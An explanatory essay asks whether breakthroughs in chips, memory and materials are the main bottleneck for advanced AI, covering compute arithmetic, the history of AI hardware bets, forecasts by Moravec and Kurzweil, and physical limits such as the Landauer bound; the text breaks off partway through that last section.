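# Are hardware and materials breakthroughs the main bottleneck on the path to advanced AI?

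## What the claim says and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on computer chips. A chip is a small piece of silicon crystal with billions of microscopic switches, which manufacturers build from thin layers of metals, insulators and other substances. Engineers have been making the switches smaller for sixty years, and for most of that time computing became cheaper as they did so. Some people think that AI much more capable than today's will require a breakthrough in chips, memory or the materials used to make them. Others think that existing types of hardware are good enough, and that AI is held back by a shortage of ideas, data, money, electricity or factories.

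Kai Beckmann made the case for materials in "Why materials science is key to unlocking the next frontier of AI development", published in MIT Technology Review in December 2024. He then ran the electronics business of Merck KGaA, a German pharmaceuticals and technology group that he has led since May 2026 (Merck KGaA, *Kai Beckmann*). The electronics business sells materials, equipment and services to chipmakers (Investment Reports, *Kai Beckmann*, 2025), so he was arguing for the importance of his own products. His earlier essay, *Material Intelligence* (2024), argues that better AI needs more powerful chips. Shrinking the structures on a chip is getting harder as they approach physical limits, so manufacturers join several small chips together or build upwards in layers. These designs need materials that are new to chipmaking, partly because copper conducts badly at a width of a few nanometres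 (billionths of a metre) and stacked layers trap heat.

MIT Technology Review published another piece on the theme in 2026, "Advancing next-gen AI with materials science innovation", which it marked as sponsored. Syensqo, a company that sells sealing materials for chipmaking equipment, produced the piece. In it, Christine McGuinness and Devang Khariwala claim that advanced materials "are defining the limits of what is possible", though elsewhere they more modestly describe "familiar engineering challenges being pushed to new extremes". McGuinness and Winigah, of the organisation Hello Tomorrow, make the same case in *Advanced Specialty Materials*, where they call materials "the hidden constraint".

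Joseph Krause, whose company Radical AI runs an automated laboratory for finding new materials, states the claim most boldly. In *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, Krause (2026) argues that materials hold AI back more than models do. The title's figures, which he takes from IBM, are for discovering one new material. Most of his examples concern fusion reactors, batteries and jet engines, so they bear on how soon AI changes the physical economy rather than on how capable AI can become.

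Some people who make a case for new materials have nothing to sell. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers found that niobium phosphide conducts better than copper in extremely thin wires. The researchers suggest that such a material could make future chips faster and less wasteful, which could be true even if AI progress doesn't depend on it.

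The vendors' commercial interest does not make their argument wrong, but the argument treats a need for materials as evidence of a shortage. Beckmann is right that chips cannot be made without chemical materials. Chips also require electricity and clean water, and AI can need any of these inputs without being short of it.

### From the transistor to the training run

A chip contains transistors, which are switches that either pass an electric current or block it. These two states represent the digits 1 and 0. A processor is a chip that uses its transistors to do arithmetic. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), processors originally designed to draw images, which do many calculations at once. Process technology is the set of materials and manufacturing steps that determines how small and fast the transistors are and how much power they use.

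Memory holds the numbers that a processor works on. Most of it sits on separate chips, so the processor must keep fetching data from them. If memory improves more slowly than processors do, the processors end up waiting for data, which engineers call the memory wall. In an interview, *Infinita Lab founder on AI, hardware limitations and the future* (Buntz, 2024), the founder of a materials-testing company said that memory was "the real bottleneck" in AI. Manufacturers' main remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor. Joining the two on one base is called advanced packaging.

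A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, processors feed the model examples (for a chatbot, fragments of text called tokens), measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. They repeat this for weeks or months. After training, the developer needs more computing each time the model answers a user.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, in effect one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number done per second. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training the final version of a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, whose guide appears as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, work it out from the hardware with an identity:

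training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed used × time

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, each with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of top speed. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, because processors wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI also gives a way to estimate the total from the model itself, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on at least 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The same cluster would perform that many operations in about three days.

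Only some terms in the identity depend on device physics. A better transistor raises FLOP/s per chip, and better memory raises the share of those FLOP/s that gets used. Developers can increase the other two terms by buying more of the same chips and training for longer. Training runs have been getting longer. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, but by only 3.2 a year for runs of a fixed length. Longer runs would then account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, although the two estimates have wide, overlapping error margins.

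Better methods also raise effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a lab uses four times as much compute, and its methods need a third as much as before for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

The multiplication is a simplification, because the efficiency gain is uncertain and may depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of about 4 times using one family of models as the yardstick and about 20 times using another. For lack of data, it assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gain it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose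 benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. If that is right, a lab with little compute would have missed most of the improvement, and part of what looks like progress in ideas comes from having more hardware.

### Three versions of the claim

"AI is waiting for better hardware" can mean at least three things.

The ceiling version has two parts: present chips are near a physical limit, and that limit lies below what advanced AI requires. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk made the case for the first part and predicted that transistors would stop shrinking within a decade. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has since argued that processors have little room left to improve. Manufacturers still plan for smaller transistors. *Merck ramps up AI semiconductor materials push as Level Up nears completion* (Kuo, 2026) reports that Merck expects its customers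 to move from the "2 nm" generation of chips towards "1.4 nm". *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM has shown a chip technology with nearly twice the density of its own 2 nm design and hopes to see it on the market in about five years. Even a firm limit on transistors would not prove the second part, which also requires showing how much computing advanced AI takes and that no affordable number of ordinary chips could supply it.

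In the new-device version of the claim, AI needs new kinds of hardware more than it needs more of today's transistors and memory. Examples include processors that compute with light and memristors, which are components whose resistance depends on the charge that has already passed through them. Someone could believe this and still think that silicon has decades of improvement left. An advanced AI running on ordinary silicon would refute the claim, and each new ability that appears on ordinary silicon slightly weakens it.

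The pace version holds that AI improves about as fast as the computing power behind it grows, and doesn't mention limits or new devices. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make this precise in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks at a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and the doubling time becomes fourteen months. This result depends on the assumption, which they call contestable, that new algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. It leaves out the possibility that AI systems quickly improve their own software on a fixed stock of machines.

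The pace version can be true even if the ceiling and new-device versions are both false. Suppose the A100 were the last processor anyone ever designed. A developer who bought 100,000 of them instead of 10,000 would still have ten times the training compute, and if the pace version is right, its models would improve accordingly. Progress would slow when the buying slowed. Computing power would set the speed of AI progress without AI hitting a hardware ceiling or needing a new device. But price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, would stand still, so ten times as many chips would cost ten times as much. Better materials could therefore speed AI up by making computing cheaper, even if AI never strictly needed them. The plentiful evidence that compute matters supports the pace version but not the other two.

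### Two tests for a bottleneck

A bottleneck here means the input that would speed up progress most if it were less scarce, given the current supply of the others. Two thought experiments can help identify it. The freeze test is to imagine that the input stops improving while everything else keeps improving, and consider whether progress would stall. The plenty test is to imagine that the input suddenly becomes abundant while everything else stays the same, and consider whether progress would jump.

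The answers depend on whether inputs are substitutes or complements. Inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if more of one is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. For example, suppose a lab has two inputs, compute and ideas, each measured in arbitrary units. Its output is their sum if they are perfect substitutes, and the smaller of the two if they are perfect complements.

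| How the inputs combine | Start | Freeze test: compute frozen, ideas double | Plenty test: compute × 10, ideas unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: 10 compute, 10 ideas | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Complements: 10 compute, 10 ideas | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Complements: 10 compute, 30 ideas | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In both rows of complements, freezing compute leaves the lab stuck at 10. Abundant compute helps only where ideas are already ahead. Showing that AI would stall without better chips passes the freeze test, but the same could be shown for electricity. The plenty test is needed to distinguish a bottleneck from an input that is merely necessary. A hardware overhang exists when extra hardware would achieve nothing because the software cannot yet use the hardware it has.

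Real inputs fall between these extremes, and their relationship may change over time. In the formula for effective compute, a better algorithm can make up for having fewer chips, so the two look like substitutes. But if finding that algorithm took thousands of trial runs, the two were complements during its development. Much of the disagreement about hardware is over how much algorithmic progress depends on chips for such experiments.

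Passing both tests would still not show that AI needs a scientific breakthrough, because known methods might be enough to increase the supply. Only new science or a new kind of device can lift a breakthrough constraint, whereas more factories, power plants or money can lift a capacity constraint using known methods. The distinction applies to electricity as much as to chips, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of energy as though it were a breakthrough constraint.

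Merck's own results illustrate the difference. In August 2026 Beckmann said that the company's customers were short of capacity in AI-related technologies and had sold almost all of it for most of the following year (Reuters, *KI-Boom treibt Merck an*, 2026). By the third quarter Merck's semiconductor business was growing at almost 19% a year on demand for AI chips (Reuters, *KI-Boom und neue Arzneien treiben Merck an*, 2026). These customers already know how to make what they have sold, so although the shortage may well slow AI down, another factory of the same kind would relieve it.

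### What counts as advanced AI

How much computing would be enough depends on what "advanced AI" means, and the term has no agreed definition. It may mean a system that can finish a month-long project alone, one that can do most paid work, or one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A hardware limit could allow one of these systems but prevent another.

The answer can also depend on whether the goal is to reach a capability once or to run it cheaply for everyone. If a system needs 1,000 processors to do the work of one engineer, a company with a million processors could run a thousand such engineers, and the capability would clearly exist. Supplying 100 million of them the same way would take 100 billion processors. Deployment at that scale would require much more efficient methods or devices, so a materials breakthrough that was irrelevant to the first demonstration might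 determine how far the technology spread.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three versions of the claim. In some periods, computers improved and AI did not, and physics limits transistors and memory. Researchers have run old methods on new machines and new methods on old ones, and have broken down the growth in computing power by source. Recent shortages show which inputs buyers cannot get, while export controls have restricted some developers' access to the best chips. Other evidence includes how close laboratory devices are to being manufactured, forecasting models that assume slower hardware progress, and surveys of what AI researchers say they lack.

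## The historical record, 1950 to 2012

Between 1950 and 2012, computers became hundreds of millions of times faster, but for much of that time AI hardly seemed to benefit. Almost from the start, AI researchers disagreed about why.

### Programs or power

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought that hardware was already nearly good enough. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹, about half the content of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷. He saw little need for extra speed, because the machines' parts worked about a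 thousand times faster than nerve cells. Sixty people would need fifty years to write the program at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, so he suggested writing a simple "child" program and teaching it the rest.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the summer workshop that gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers.

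Turing's storage estimate has held up better than his view of speed. At 16 binary digits per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 3 × 10¹² digits, some 3,000 times his figure, and smaller models that can hold a conversation come much closer to it. But he assumed that teaching the child machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, and he did not estimate the computation involved. The first electronic computers did a few thousand calculations a second. At 3,000 a second, GPT-3's training run would have taken about three trillion years. Someone may yet find a training method that needs far less computation, so this doesn't refute Turing in principle, but no programmer in 1950 could have used the method that eventually worked.

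Hans Moravec, then a graduate student in robotics at Stanford, argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that AI researchers were badly short of computing power. He estimated that human vision handles ten images a second, each of about a million points, and passes each image through about a thousand layers of simple operations, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the factor to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. His second estimate, based on the number of nerve cells and how often they can fire, made the whole brain about a million times more powerful than the PDP-10. He compared AI researchers to aircraft designers with feeble engines, who must get everything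 else right to leave the ground.

His supervisor was John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that existing computers might manage it if someone programmed them well enough. He also argued that if a brute-force vision method would work with a million times the speed, it would also work slowly on a PDP-10. By Moravec's own figures, one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Laboratories had that much computer time to spare, so they should have been able to demonstrate the method.

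This is a good objection to the idea that finished programs needed only faster machines. It is weaker against Moravec's other argument, that more power would let researchers compare many rival schemes by experiment, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture will not try many schemes. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase in power, so the two men disagreed mostly about whether that power was needed to run an intelligent program or to discover one.

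### Thirty years at one MIPS

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). The general improvement in computers therefore did not settle whether hardware was the main bottleneck for AI. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had used the largest computers in existence. Later, budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew, so laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. They paid $100,000 for 1 MIPS in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and $1,000 in 1990.

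After 1990, the price of computers could hardly fall further, and their power began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles improved over the same period. Text readers running at about 10 MIPS had relied on hand-designed descriptions of the parts of letters, while those running above 100 MIPS could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

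If Moravec's account is right, AI researchers did not have the faster computers that were developed during the decades when AI failed to improve. Those decades are therefore poor evidence that hardware was unimportant. They are also no evidence that a hardware breakthrough was missing, because weapons laboratories and codebreakers were using faster machines at the time.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) was interested but not convinced. He asked whose computer had to be powerful enough for AI to arrive. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers have 100 MIPS each, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. AI then arrives in year 20. Dismissing seven in eight researchers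 and spending their share on computers moves the date to year 17, provided that the remaining 125 can make all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do it, however well equipped, because they could not make enough trials. So even the strongest advocate of raw computing power thought that, below some number of researchers, better hardware could not make up for having fewer people.

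Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of chess, vision and speech came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast machines. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in chess, vision and speech would naturally follow computer speed, but the pattern might not hold for the other problems. Moravec replied with little evidence beyond his view that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs large amounts of both computing and knowledge. Later events have tended to support him. Language once looked like the clearest case of missing knowledge, but models acquired much of that knowledge by processing text on very large machines.

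### Five large bets

Governments and companies tried to make large advances with new hardware. In 1976 Moravec named one such effort, at IBM, as a longer-term source of computing power. The IBM project used Josephson junctions, which are switches made of two superconductors separated by a thin insulator. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but the ones IBM used worked only within a few degrees of absolute zero.

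IBM had already failed with an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron. Physics Today's *Between research and development* describes a 100-person cryotron programme, with money from the US National Security Agency, that IBM wound up in stages by 1965. According to Physics Today's *Josephson computer technology*, IBM began work on the Josephson device in 1964 and in 1966 demonstrated a logic circuit that switched in less than a billionth of a second. IBM gave up in 1983, after spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Physics Today reported two main reasons: silicon had improved so fast that the device's advantage was shrinking, and the engineers had trouble designing the small, fast memory that the processor needed.

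Japanese researchers continued the work, and Tech Monitor reported that the country's Electrotechnical Laboratory later claimed a complete four-chip computer with 26,000 junctions that could perform a billion instructions a second. The switch therefore worked, but IBM failed at the memory and could not keep up with ordinary technology, which was still improving.

Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon, had a similar history. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for his Cray-3, which was meant to be ten times faster than the Cray-2. When the Livermore weapons laboratory withdrew its order, the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray* put spending since 1985 at more than $200 million. The Computer History Museum counts only one sale, of a partially completed machine. Another Cray-3 ran climate simulations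 at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* records that the centre's atmospheric model helped Cray's company find a fault in the square-root circuit, which the company repaired three months later. The fault was in the logic design and had nothing to do with gallium arsenide. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, with debts of $18.8 million (Los Angeles Times, 1995), and laid off 300 people. Customers were turning to machines with many cheap silicon processors, and Cray would not adopt that design.

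Unlike those two projects, the Lisp machine was designed for AI. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ordinary computers ran slowly. Engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer whose circuits checked the type of each piece of data while doing the arithmetic, and around 1980 they founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell it, typically for well over $50,000. The machines worked and their users loved them. But by 1987 general-purpose workstations ran Lisp about as well for much less money, and the businesses that had bought AI programs were losing interest because the programs cost too much to maintain. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993.

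Japan's Fifth Generation project was larger. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 and spent about $400 million over ten years on parallel computers designed for logical inference. Its planners hoped for machines that would translate languages, hold conversations and reason from large stores of knowledge. The engineers delivered working computers with hundreds of processors, but nobody produced the reasoning software that would have made them useful. By 1992 the hardware also had to compete with faster ordinary processors.

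The US Department of Defense answered with the Strategic Computing programme, described in Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). It spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, parallel computers and AI software. Its goals were a self-driving land vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle-management system. The programme produced useful computer technology but fell far short of machine intelligence. It supported the Connection Machine, an array of thousands of tiny processors. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec recalled trying half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto one in 1992. Because the processors spent so long exchanging data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the same as two of the workstations on his desk. Other laboratories that had received the machines also made little use of them.

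The vehicle is harder to classify. Its vision software was weak in the 1980s, which looks like a software failure. Yet vehicles from Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon University project that the programme had helped fund, made long road trips in the mid-1990s, once their computers reached about 100 MIPS. Moravec took this as a sign that the earlier vehicles had lacked computing power. But the programs had improved along with the computers, so the trips don't show which mattered more.

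A better device would have helped AI only after it became cheap. If IBM had succeeded in building Josephson computers and sold them in 1985, the buyers would probably have been the customers who already bought supercomputers, while AI laboratories went on buying 1-MIPS machines.

### Materials that reached the factory

Many new materials did succeed, usually by replacing one part of the silicon transistor and leaving the rest unchanged. The gate, the part that turns the current on and off, was aluminium in early chips. Aluminium melts too easily to survive the hot manufacturing steps, so engineers had to add it after them and leave room for misalignment. A silicon gate survives the heat, so engineers can make it first and use it as a stencil for the regions on either side, which makes transistors smaller and faster.

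Copper carries current better than aluminium, but its atoms move into the silicon and ruin the transistors, and manufacturers could not etch it in the usual way. IBM surrounded the copper with a barrier layer and deposited it in pre-cut grooves. Later the insulator under the gate became so thin, about five atoms, that current leaked through it. Intel adopted a hafnium compound, a "high-k" material that works just as well in a thicker layer, and switched to a metal gate to suit it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints patterns on a chip with 13.5-nanometre light, which allows finer detail than the 193-nanometre light that manufacturers had relied on.

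| Advance | Laboratory result | Volume production | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon gate | 1967, Bell Labs | 1969, Intel memory chips | About 2 |
| Copper wiring | 1980s, IBM | 1998, IBM processors | More than 10 |
| High-k insulator and metal gate | 2003, Intel announcement | 2007, Intel processors | 4, after years of earlier research |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986, first printed patterns, NTT (Japan) | 2019, TSMC and Samsung | 33 |

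The delays depend heavily on what counts as the laboratory result, but the silicon gate needed little new equipment and took a couple of years, while the lithography needed a new light source, mirrors and printing chemicals and took over three decades. Anyone who expects a current laboratory device to change AI within five years is assuming that, like the silicon gate, it will need little new equipment.

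These advances are the best historical support for Beckmann's case for materials, because chips would have stopped improving several times without them. Moravec recalled that experienced engineers had predicted the end of progress in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip approached 3 micrometres, and again in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres. The first time, the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies developed them when they had to. He also expected that components that used quantum interference would start to take over after about 2008. They did not, and conventional transistors kept shrinking well past the size at which he thought they would need replacing.

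Sustaining this progress took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, about 35% a year, with the effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling a chip's density in the usual two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the paper's simple model, growth equals the number of researchers times their productivity, so a research effort of the 1970s size would by then have produced growth of only about 2% a year. The industry found the necessary advances in materials by spending more each decade, funded by revenue from computers and phones.

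### The end of Dennard scaling

One of the benefits of smaller transistors did run out. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage in the same proportion. The power a switching transistor uses is approximately

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

where capacitance measures how much charge it takes to change the voltage. Divide every length and the voltage by 1.4. The capacitance falls by 1.4 and the square of the voltage by 2, while the frequency can rise by 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

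Around 2005 manufacturers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because a transistor designed for a very low voltage does not switch off completely and wastes power while idle. At a constant voltage, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Asterisk reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004 and that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

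Until this physical rule failed, a programmer could wait two years and the same program would run faster. Afterwards the extra transistors went into additional processors on the same chip, which help only if the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. Much ordinary software is hard to split this way. A neural network, a program loosely modelled on nerve cells whose parameters are adjusted in training, is much easier to split because most of its work consists of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers that do not depend on one another. The change therefore hurt most of computing but shifted the advantage towards neural networks, which were then out of favour in AI.

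### Games cards and AlexNet

In 1998 Moravec told a commentator on his paper that graphics hardware was a strong example of a specialised chip, "if not AI", and that its advantage might not last. Video-game players paid for steady improvements in graphics processors. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for other kinds of arithmetic.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, which had sold for about $500 each. The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had to recognise a thousand kinds of object, with five guesses for each picture. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. Within a few years most researchers in computer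 vision had switched to neural networks.

Training took five to six days. Each card could do about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, so at 30% of top speed the run used about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. One of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines would have needed about 16,000 years. An ordinary processor of 2012 was perhaps ten times slower than a card, so each of the team's many attempts would have taken a couple of months instead of a week.

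Large networks could also be trained without graphics cards. Also in 2012, researchers at Google trained a network of about a billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary computers over three days. The following year, Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards. Without the cards, a rich company could have reached similar results at higher cost, but a university group would have had to wait.

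AlexNet also depended on advances other than hardware. This type of network dated from the 1980s, but the Toronto team used newer techniques that sped up training and stopped the network from simply memorising its examples. They trained it on photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had first published in 2009. A laboratory given the same graphics cards in 1990 would have produced something impressive, but probably not AlexNet, because nobody had that many labelled photographs.

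The two cards cost about $1,000 together, while the five large bets had cost well over $1.5 billion. The project that helped AI most was meant for games rather than AI, and it depended on no new material or device. Games gave it a mass market, which the five bets had lacked, and that market kept prices falling whether or not any AI program worked.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, drew a more worrying lesson from this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than other ideas. Neural networks fared poorly for decades because computers were bad at parallel arithmetic, then succeeded because of graphics chips made for video games. She argues that today's AI chips make neural networks even easier to run and make other approaches harder to try. If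 she is right, a better approach to AI might depend on hardware that nobody has built, which would support the new-device version of the claim.

No one can measure how good the losing ideas were, because they never ran at a useful scale. Neural networks, the one clear example, eventually won. Computing per dollar grew about tenfold every four years over the quarter-century to 2017, according to AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), so an idea at a tenfold disadvantage would have been about four years behind, a short delay in the history of a field. Hooker's argument is stronger after 2005, when ordinary processors stopped speeding up every program and waiting for faster ones became less useful. It is a reason to fund unusual hardware, but not evidence that AI needs any particular device.

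### What the early forecasts got right

The cases above are few and famous. They leave out small failed projects, which left few records, and routine improvements in silicon, which nobody calls bets. Hindsight also affects the diagnoses. The Fifth Generation looks like a software failure partly because everyone now knows that its logic-based approach lost. The failures are also not independent. Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and Lisp machines all lost to silicon when it was improving rapidly, so together they are close to a single observation. A new device might do better against silicon that is improving slowly.

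Forecasts are less affected by hindsight than retrospective accounts. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when affordable hardware would match the brain's computing power.

Moravec's first forecast failed badly. He estimated in a 1976 essay that $1,000 would buy a processor and memory somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, that a million of these would match a human, and that prices would fall a thousandfold in ten years. On those assumptions, a million dollars would have bought human equivalence in about 1986. By his own later figures, it would have bought about a hundred workstations, each about as powerful as one of those processors, which is 10,000 times too few. He had priced bare components, and a workstation includes a screen and a disk, but those cannot explain so large a gap. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) records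 how his estimates changed afterwards. The computing power he thought was needed to match the brain rose from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s, and his predicted date for human equivalence slipped to about 2030.

Moravec derived the last of those figures from the retina, which detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach that speed before 2030. Getting there from the 500 MIPS of an AI researcher's machine in 1998 required speed to double about every 22 months, much slower than the yearly doubling he saw at the time.

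This time the hardware came close to the target. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 for $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 money), does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The comparison is generous, because MIPS describes general-purpose processors, which remain far short of the target. As with AlexNet, the gain came from the parallel chips that he had expected to lose their advantage.

Kurzweil set a higher bar in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the brain by 2019, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) converts the price to about $6,000 and cites an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion calculations a second, about 1,800 times too few. Cheaper computing power was available, but six gaming graphics cards at about $1,000 each would have delivered only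 some 80 trillion, still about 250 times too few.

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that four kinds of computing technology had improved exponentially before the integrated circuit, and that he expected the growth to continue. A personal computer of 1999 did about a billion operations a second, so his forecast required a tenfold gain about every two years and nine months. But the trend AI Impacts found was slower than this even in its fastest decades, and by 2017 a tenfold gain in the price-performance of graphics processors was taking 10 to 16 years.

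The two men's figures for the brain differ by a factor of 200, so by the same hardware record one of them is nearly right and the other clearly wrong. Nobody in 1998 could say which figure was better. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on Moravec's paper, counted signals between groups of nerve cells and got 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Matching the brain's processing power did not by itself produce human-level AI. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain in a decade. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times his figure for the brain, but no one had a program that could make it think like a person. On his figures this was a hardware overhang. He could reply that such a machine was too expensive to use for AI experiments, and he had predicted that nobody would use one that way.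 He also foresaw that developers would train programs on large central computers and then copy them to small ones, but he guessed that the large computers might be 1,000 times more powerful than the small. The cluster of 10,000 A100 processors described earlier is about 30,000 times more powerful than his home computer.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, expected researchers to achieve it by reverse-engineering the brain. They have instead made most of their progress by training networks on text. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that his software forecast was more controversial than his hardware forecast. The hardware prediction was off by a factor of hundreds, yet AI systems that converse and write programs arrived before 2029. Cheap brain-sized hardware was evidently not a precondition for these systems,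 at least when companies were willing to run them on large numbers of processors.

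## Physical limits of chips and memory

According to the ceiling version of the hardware claim, today's chips are near a physical limit that is too low for advanced AI. Physics limits how little energy an operation can use, how small a transistor can be, how fast memory can deliver data, and how quickly a signal can travel between processors. Chips are still far from some of these limits, but slow memory already holds AI systems back.

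### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must produce heat. A stored bit (one binary digit) has two possible states. To erase it, a circuit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Entropy equals Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so erasing a bit lowers its entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T that requires

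minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the Landauer bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, taking Boltzmann's constant k as 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate its efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the Landauer bound for erasing one bit.

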